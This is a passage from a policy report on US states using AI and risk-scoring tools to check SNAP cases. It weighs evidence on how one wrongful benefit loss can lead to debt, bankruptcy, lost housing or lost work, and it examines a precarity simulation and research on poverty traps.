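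| West Virginia | The same SAS product, for nearly $900,000 | Full operation expected by early 2027 | Officials say caseworkers will still decide |

The software checks case information for inconsistencies, but the published accounts do not list its inputs or their weights. Michigan's tool is partly rule-based, and its rules could be as simple as checking whether two income figures match. The Nevada product gives each potential error a risk score, which does not measure the chance that a claimant is dishonest.

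Michigan completed 17,500 reviews with MiCARA in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state senate subcommittee in March 2026 that this was "a massive improvement". He had presented the tool as a way to review more cases while the state prepared for the new federal rules (States Newsroom, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases, so its staff may be spending much of their time on false positives.

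SAS, the software company that sells the Nevada system, said the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the tool has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, but the state could know this only by re-examining cases in which people lost or were refused benefits after the tool flagged them. SAS has used the new law to market the product. One of its consultants, who had toured dozens of states, said that what states once considered a "nice-to-have" had become a "must-have" (SAS).

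Other states are following, including Florida, which has set aside $4 million for machine learning to reduce its error rate. In an August letter, seven members of Congress accepted that the state had to act quickly but questioned the plan, calling the technology "relatively unproven". Advocates have told reporters there is little evidence of safeguards in the states adopting such tools (Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026)).

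### Fewer debts or more paperwork

The states have a reasonable case for using these tools. SNAP households generally have to repay an overpayment even if the agency made the mistake, so a caseworker who corrects an income figure before the first payment spares the family a debt. A tool can also find underpayments. Officials in all three states say that a person makes the decision, whereas Michigan's MiDAS issued fraud findings by itself. A flag before approval leads to a question about the case and carries no penalty.

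Critics reply that the question itself can cause harm, because a caseworker who sees a flag may ask for another payslip or a letter from an employer, and a family that cannot get it in time goes without food assistance. The ACLU of Michigan has asked the state whether its tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people whose first language is not English, and whether the state obtained federal approval. It is particularly worried about using AI where the state has an incentive to deny benefits (Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026)). Human review offers limited protection, since a caseworker under pressure to lower the error rate has the same incentive, and staff involvement did not prevent wrongful findings under MiDAS.

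Document demands were already a problem without AI. Covert (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Making It Nearly Impossible to Get Food Stamps*, describes a mother of two in Tucson, Arizona, who works full-time, receives about $700 a month and must recertify every six months. For her August 2025 renewal, she sent her documents every way she could except by fax. More than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47 per cent of its recipients, lost SNAP in the months after July 2025, as an underfunded agency applied the new law (ProPublica). Florida had the next largest fall, at under 16 per cent. Some of those who left will no longer have qualified under the stricter rules, and there is no evidence that AI caused the losses in either state. But Arizona shows how many people can lose benefits when an agency has more to verify and too few staff to do it.

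No state appears to have published data on what happened to claimants after a model flagged their cases. Total enrolment cannot isolate the effect of flagging, because it fell by more than 13 per cent nationally in a year while work requirements and other new rules took effect (PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026)). The amount of error found is not enough to show how claimants fared either, since a state can prevent an overpayment by correcting a case or by driving the family away.

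More useful figures would be the shares of flags that led to upward and downward corrections, the number of extra documents requested, and the number of flagged families who lost benefits over paperwork and then qualified again within a few months. If overpayment debts fell and the number of such families did not rise, the tool would probably be helping. If the error rate fell but the separate federal measure showed more wrongful denials, that would suggest the opposite.

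The clearest test would hide a random selection of flags from caseworkers and compare those families with the ones whose flags caseworkers saw. Staff could correct any errors in the hidden cases after a few months, without charging the families for the delay. West Virginia could also introduce its system in some counties before others, in random order. In Britain, the department could choose some Targeted Case Reviews with the new model and others at random, then count suspended payments, underpayments and new debts as well as money saved. It already sends staff a random sample of advance requests, so it has most of what it needs for such a comparison.

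## How one adverse decision can lead to the next

A family that loses SNAP over a missing payslip has less money for food that month. It may then fall behind on rent, borrow at a high rate or get a worse score in an agency's database, depending on its savings and on how landlords, lenders and officials respond. Automated decisions trap people in poverty only if much of this sequence happens regularly, and the evidence is far better for the early steps than for the later ones.

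### Six links in the chain

| Link | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| A decision cuts or delays income | Enrolment fell in Indiana's automated counties, and agencies in Michigan and Australia recorded what they took | Measured for automated systems |
| The family misses bills | Overdue card debt rose where SNAP rules tightened | Measured for benefit losses in general |
| It borrows at high cost | Card balances rose in the same places, and poorer people took out fewer expensive loans when unemployment benefits were higher | Measured for cards, only a correlation for the costliest loans |
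| Its credit record suffers | Disability benefits reduce bankruptcies, and credit scores fell in Indiana's automated counties | Measured for disability benefits, uncertain for Indiana |
| It has trouble with housing or work | Disability benefits reduce foreclosures, and longer penalties in cash aid reduced employment | Measured as an effect of benefits, but the part played by bad credit is only plausible |
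| New records count against it later | Some risk scores use financial problems or interrupted benefits as inputs | Plausible, because the inputs are known but their effect over time is not |

The claim that the whole chain is common is unproven, and good evidence for each link would not be enough to prove it. Suppose each of the last five links follows from the one before it half the time. Of 1,000 people who lose income, 500 would miss bills, 250 would borrow at high cost, and only about 31 would reach the last link. The true shares are unknown. Families can also skip links. Michigan, for example, seized tax refunds from people who had never missed a bill.

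### Two months without SNAP

An invented household shows how much depends on savings. A mother of two takes home $1,700 a month and receives $450 in SNAP, the 2019 average for TANF families on SNAP (Richard and Bart, 2025, *Penalties in the Safety Net*). She spends $1,000 on rent, $550 on food, $300 on transport and $250 on utilities and a phone, which leaves $50.

The agency then closes her SNAP case for two months by mistake and reopens it without paying the missing $900. It also decides that it overpaid her by $540 the year before, and deducts $45 from her benefit each month for a year. She cannot cut her spending, so any shortfall becomes unpaid rent, and her landlord charges $25 for each month she ends owing rent.

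| End of month | What has happened | If she began with $200 | If she began with $2,100, a month's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No SNAP | Owes $225 | Has $1,700 |
| 2 | No SNAP | Owes $650 | Has $1,300 |
| 3 | SNAP resumes and deductions begin | Owes $670 | Has $1,305 |
| 14 | Last deduction | Owes $890 | Has $1,360 |
| 29 | Normal budget | Owes $515 | Has $2,110, slightly more than at the start |
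| 49 | Normal budget | Has $10 | Recovered long ago |

If she starts with $200 in savings, she runs out halfway through the first month, pays $1,200 in late fees, and needs just over four years to clear the arrears. If she starts with a month's spending in savings, she loses the same $1,440 to the agency but pays no late fees, and is back where she started after 29 months.

Few landlords would wait four years, so the poorer household would probably face eviction long before month 49. A real family would also cut back. If food pantries and skipped meals saved the household $200 in each of the first two months, it would clear the arrears in month 32. And if the agency paid the missing $900 when it reopened the case, the household would be out of debt that month, even with the deductions. Prompt back payment may therefore matter more to such a family than a later apology or refund.

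If the late fee were $50, the debt of the household that began with $200 would grow to $1,240 while the deductions lasted and then stay there, because the fee would use up its whole monthly surplus. A household that began with $800 would get through the two months without owing anything and slowly rebuild its savings, while one that began with $790 would end up permanently in debt. The example would then meet the economists' strict definition of a poverty trap, whereas with the $25 fee it shows only precarity, since the family eventually gets out of debt.

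### Missed bills and borrowing

The 2025 government shutdown interrupted SNAP in much the same way for millions of real households. *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown* describes how uncertainty about the use of contingency funds led to late or partial payments that November. *Lasting impact* (2025), a report from Propel, which runs an app for SNAP recipients, draws on surveys of more than 8,900 households between late October and early December. Depending on the survey, 34 to 41 per cent had put off paying essential bills, and 40 to 48 per cent had borrowed money or food from friends or family.

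Many of these households would have done so in an ordinary month, so the figures overstate what the delay caused. Propel found that 32 per cent of households had used food pantries in the month before its August survey, compared with as many as 47 per cent around the shutdown. In early December, Propel (2025) found that households whose November payment had been late reported sharply worse outcomes than others, though it had not chosen the two groups at random.

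Some of the damage continued after the delayed benefits arrived. In Propel's *Thanksgiving aftershocks* (2025), a survey of 1,528 recipients a week after the shutdown ended, nearly 40 per cent expected to need one to three months to recover financially. One mother, Evelyn, wrote that her family was losing its car because it had spent the car payment on baby formula.

Dodini, Larrimore and Tranfaglia (2022) made a more careful comparison for the Federal Reserve in *Financial Repercussions of SNAP Work Requirements*. Adults aged 18 to 49 who are not disabled and have no children at home can normally receive SNAP for only three months in three years unless they work or train for at least 80 hours a month. The government waived this rule nationwide in 2010, and the rule returned to different counties at different times. Dodini and colleagues compared credit records in counties where it had returned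 with those in nearby counties where it had not. They included people in the affected age range who had no mortgage and whose credit score had been under 700.

After the rule returned, the average card balance was $512 higher, a rise of 29 per cent. The share of people with overdue card debt rose by 1.3 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. The risk of overdue debt grew for three years and stayed high for at least six. Balances also rose faster at first in states that denied SNAP to people with more than a small amount of savings. After a year, the risk of overdue debt had risen about twice as much in those states as elsewhere. This fits the invented household, in which savings delayed or prevented the debt.

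The estimated effects seem too large, however. The credit records do not show who received SNAP, and Dodini and colleagues estimate that the rule's targets were at most 7 to 10 per cent of the sample. The share of the whole sample that had applied for credit rose by about 12 percentage points in the first quarter. Even if the rule had caused every target to apply, their applications would have raised the share by at most 10 points. Dodini and colleagues suggest that partners and relatives may have borrowed too, but some other difference between the counties could also have contributed. When they instead compared people just under and just over the age limit, they found a smaller increase in borrowing. The Indiana study of debt and crime has the same weakness.

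Some loans cost more than card debt. In *Inequality in High-Cost Borrowing and Unemployment Insurance Generosity in US States*, Berger, Brown and colleagues studied loans from lenders outside mainstream banking, the most expensive unsecured loans in their data. During the pandemic, people in the poorest quarter of households were 24 per cent less likely to take out such a loan when their state's unemployment benefits were at their most generous than when they were at their least. Better-off households took out slightly more of these loans when benefits were generous. The study accounted for fixed differences between states and for national changes over time, but states that changed their benefits may have changed other policies too, so this is weaker evidence than a policy experiment.

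### Bankruptcy and the loss of a home

*Disability and Distress* (Deshpande, Gross and Su, 2021) provides the strongest evidence on these later links. It studies the two main American disability programmes, Social Security Disability Insurance and Supplemental Security Income. Examiners use more lenient standards for applicants who have turned 50, and still more lenient ones from 55. Applicants who get a decision shortly after one of these birthdays are therefore more likely to be approved than those who get one shortly before.

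An earlier draft, *Income-Support Programs and Financial Distress* (2019), explains the method in detail. The approval rate was about 20 percentage points higher just after the birthdays than six months before them. Deshpande and colleagues linked the applications to court and property records and, in simplified form, calculated:

effect of approval = difference in bankruptcy rate / difference in approval rate

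If the share of people who got benefits was 20 percentage points higher in the older group, and the share who went bankrupt was 0.1 percentage points lower, approval would have reduced the chance of bankruptcy by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 percentage points.

According to the published version, approval reduced bankruptcies by 20 per cent, foreclosures by 33 per cent and home sales by 15 per cent. The draft's figure for bankruptcies was 31 per cent, so the size of that effect is less certain than its direction. In the draft, about 2.5 per cent of applicants just under the age limits went bankrupt within three years. A 20 per cent reduction from that level would prevent about one bankruptcy for every 200 people approved.

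The study is particularly relevant to delays because many people whom the agency first turned down reapplied and got benefits later. The comparison is therefore largely between receiving money early and receiving it late. Applicants also tended to apply when their finances were at their worst, so a software fault or staff shortage that makes them wait a few extra months leaves them without the money when they most need it.

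The percentages do not apply directly to SNAP or to fraud investigations. Disability insurance paid an average of $1,197 a month in 2017, far more than most families get from SNAP, and the disability programmes also provide health insurance. The applicants in the comparison were about 50 or 55, and the foreclosure result covers only homeowners. Eviction matters more to most people on means-tested benefits, but the estimates for it were too imprecise to be useful.

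Financial distress also fell after the decision among people the agency had refused, probably because some of them found other ways to cope. A study that followed only refused applicants might therefore have concluded that the refusal did no harm, while one that followed only approved applicants would have given the benefits too much credit.

### When losing one benefit costs a family another

Richard and Bart's study of TANF in Michigan comes closest to showing one decision leading to another. Michigan removes a whole family from the programme if an adult does not meet its work requirements. In October 2011 the state lengthened the penalty for a second violation from three months to six, and changed the penalty for a third from twelve months to a lifetime ban. Richard and Bart compared people who received a second penalty in the two years before the change with those who received one in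 the two years after. They followed both groups through TANF, SNAP, Medicaid and wage records, and weighted them to be similar in age, race, family size and past use of benefits.

While a family is on TANF, Michigan assumes that its income and assets are low enough for SNAP and Medicaid. Once a penalty removes the family from TANF, the family must prove this with documents at its next recertification. If it misses the deadline or can't find the documents, it loses SNAP and Medicaid too.

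Six months after the penalty began, adults with the longer penalty were 5.7 percentage points less likely to be on SNAP than those with the shorter one, and 4.6 points less likely to be on Medicaid. Enrolment also fell further among the other members of their households, most of whom were children who generally still qualified. These gaps closed once the longer penalties had ended. Under both penalties, SNAP enrolment fell by about 20 per cent in the two years after the penalty began, but the penalties did not cause all of this fall, since some families would have left the programme anyway.

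The effect on work lasted longer. After two years, the longer penalty had reduced employment by 13.8 percentage points, mostly because fewer people found jobs. Richard and Bart suggest that families without cash aid may have been unable to pay for the childcare, transport or phone service they needed to look for work. They calculate that households with the three-month penalty had $2,684 less over two years than if their income had stayed at its earlier level, and that the longer penalty cost a further $1,951. The second loss is 73 per cent of the first and about 10 per cent of the household's total resources. The paper's conclusion wrongly describes it as a 73 per cent fall in resources.

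The economy was recovering from the recession during these years, which makes the employment result less certain. To allow for this, Richard and Bart also made a comparison with people who had only one penalty, which lasted three months both before and after the change. The estimated fall in employment shrank to 8.7 points and the extra loss to $1,423. Some people may also have stayed away from TANF because they feared the lifetime ban, so the three more months without aid may not explain the whole effect.

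Michigan imposed these penalties deliberately on people it had found in breach of a rule, and it used no risk score. But a family would face the same paperwork problem if software had removed them by mistake. Omega Young had similar losses in Indiana, where she lost Medicaid over a missed appointment and then lost food stamps and free transport. The result probably applies best to programmes that accept each other's decisions as proof of eligibility. This saves families a lot of paperwork while they are enrolled, but one mistaken closure can put several benefits at risk.

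### When the record reaches the next decision

The last link requires a loss to affect data that a later system uses. This could happen with Rotterdam's count of days with financial problems or the French score's count of changes to RSA, the basic income support. If the French agency wrongly stopped a household's RSA, then restored it, and recorded both as changes, the newer model would raise a predicted chance of 5 per cent to about 8.7 per cent. That could move a household near the threshold into the group that inspectors check, but it would not change whether most households are checked.

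To measure this link, a researcher would have to follow the same person from one automated decision to a later one and show that the first had changed the second. The evaluations in Allegheny County did part of this by counting how often the same children were reported again, since a new report generally brings a new score. They did not estimate how much an investigation had raised that score. The audits in Rotterdam and Amsterdam did not follow people after they were flagged. Richard and Bart followed people from one programme's decision into other programmes, but they did not study automation.

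Agencies could weaken the link without waiting for such a study by deleting or correcting the records that a mistaken decision leaves behind. Allegheny County already deletes unfounded reports after about 16 months. A benefits agency could likewise exclude interruptions it caused from the data its models use.

### A simulation of repeated decisions

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2021), in *Precarity*, used a simulation to follow invented households through a series of decisions. They measured each household's instability with an index that sociologists had designed for young people's early careers. For income, a household's state each month is the tenth of the population to which its income belongs, and the index combines the states over time:

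precarity = 0.2 × start + 0.8 × variability × (1 + net decline)^1.2

variability = √(spread × turnover)

"Start" reflects the household's first state. Nokhiz and colleagues define it so that a higher value means a better position, but the index makes sense only if a higher value means a worse one. "Spread" is 0 if the household stays in one state and 1 if it spends equal time in all ten. "Turnover" is the share of months in which the household changes state. "Net decline" is the share of moves that were downward minus the share that were upward, so it runs from −1 to 1.

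Two hypothetical households each spend half of an eight-month period in a higher state and half in a lower one, so their spread is the same, about 0.30. The first spends four months in the higher state and then four in the lower, while the second alternates every month. The first therefore moves once out of a possible seven times, and the second moves all seven times. Without the start term and the extra weight that Nokhiz and colleagues give to some moves, the first household scores 0.38 and the second 0.52. The household that keeps recovering therefore gets a higher precarity score than the one that falls and stays down. A household that spends the whole period in the poorest tenth scores zero on the second part of the formula. This is reasonable for a measure of instability, but a household in a poverty trap may rarely change state.

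The simulation begins with 10,000 incomes based on American survey data for 2019, along with estimates of wealth, health and spending. In each of ten monthly rounds, a household gets a favourable decision if its income meets a fixed threshold, set so that half the households pass at the start. A favourable decision raises income by 10 per cent and an unfavourable one lowers it by 10 per cent, unless the household manages to keep its income unchanged. Nokhiz and colleagues ran one version in which households plan their spending as well as they can between decisions, and another in which they react month by month, for instance by using up savings or dropping health insurance.

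In both versions, low-income households became clearly more precarious and middle-income households somewhat more so, while high-income households stayed about as secure or became more secure. Nokhiz and colleagues call this a compounding effect.

Much of this effect follows from the decision rule. Suppose each decision cuts a household's monthly income by 10% if it is below $4,000 and raises it by 10% if it is above. After ten decisions, a household that began with $3,900 a month has about $1,360, while one that began with $4,100 has about $10,630. The rule favours people who already have more money, and each decision makes another of the same kind more likely. That may describe some lending, but a means-tested benefit works in the opposite direction, because a fall in income normally makes a family eligible for more help.

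In the version where households react month by month, Nokhiz and colleagues also built in part of the difference between income groups. They set the chance that an unfavourable decision leaves a household worse off at about 89 per cent for low-income households and 45 per cent for high-income ones, based on earlier research into how families cope with financial shocks. Richer families probably do cope better, but the simulation cannot be evidence of this because they built that assumption into it. The other version produced the pattern without these percentages, but it kept the income rule.

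Nokhiz and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. One was $1,500 a month for every household below the threshold, and the other made households less likely to fall after an unfavourable decision, as a scheme to protect jobs might. Both reduced precarity when they began in the first round but had a negligible effect when they began later, for example in round 6. Nokhiz and colleagues take this to mean that the households were already beyond recovery, but they give no figure for the result. A simpler explanation is that the index covers all ten months, so help from round 6 cannot remove the instability of the first five and has only five months to make a difference. A longer simulation that tracked savings and debt would be a better test. In the invented SNAP household, $900 in the third month cleared the arrears even though it came late.

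None of the simulation's settings come from a benefit system, and it leaves out recertification, overpayment debts, appeals and any rate of mistaken decisions. The 10 per cent change is also smaller than many real losses, since two months without SNAP cost the invented household about 21 per cent of its monthly resources each time. The simulation is most useful as a reminder to judge decision systems by what happens to a person over many decisions, but it can't be used to estimate how often automated benefits systems make people poorer.

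### Whether strict poverty traps exist

Economists disagree about how common strict poverty traps are, and most of the evidence comes from developing countries. In a strict trap, a temporary loss that takes a household below some critical level of assets keeps it poor. Without such a trap, the effects of the loss eventually fade.

In *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (2014), World Bank economists Kraay and McKenzie reviewed the evidence and found that incomes rarely stagnate in the way the standard models predict, and that the evidence for several of the proposed mechanisms is mixed. They thought traps were more likely in some settings, such as remote regions where people have few ways to earn more. People can also stay poor without such a trap, for example because of low wages, poor health or discrimination.

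*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) found a poverty trap in rural Bangladesh. A charity had given livestock, usually cows, to poor women in randomly chosen villages, and the researchers followed about 6,000 households for 11 years. Households that the gift lifted above a critical level of assets tended to keep accumulating assets and moved into better work, while those still below it tended to slip back. A cow is expensive and cannot be bought a little at a time, which helps explain why a little extra money might not be enough to escape the trap.

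The two findings are compatible, because poverty traps can be rare and still exist where earning a living requires one large purchase. For an American or European benefit claimant, the equivalent might be a working car or the deposit on a flat. Neither work shows whether losing such things has permanent effects in countries with wage labour, consumer credit and bankruptcy courts.

Researchers could use benefit records to help test whether a temporary loss of aid can trap a household in poverty. They would compare households that wrongly lost aid for a few months with similar households that did not, and follow both groups for perhaps ten years after the agency corrected the mistake. Sceptics of poverty traps would expect the gap in income and assets to close, even among households that started with very little. Economists who believe in traps would expect it to close for households that began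 with savings above some level, and to persist or grow for those that began below it. An average across all households could hide this difference. Welfare databases seldom record savings in detail, so the researchers would also need bank or credit records.

The existing studies don't meet this standard. Richard and Bart found an employment gap that remained after two years, which is too short to call it permanent. The overdue debts in Dodini and colleagues' study lasted at least six years, but the work requirement generally remained in force, so the loss of aid was not temporary. In the draft by Deshpande and colleagues, early approval reduced the chance of going bankrupt within five years by about as much as within three. That suggests it prevented some bankruptcies rather than postponing them, but people can recover from bankruptcy.

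Dutch compensation payments may offer a better test, because the flat €30,000 was far more than many families had lost. If the tax authority's records are good enough, a researcher could compare the later incomes, savings and debts of families whose losses were just above and just below the €1,500 needed to qualify. A permanent improvement among the poorest families who qualified would suggest that the money had lifted them out of a trap.
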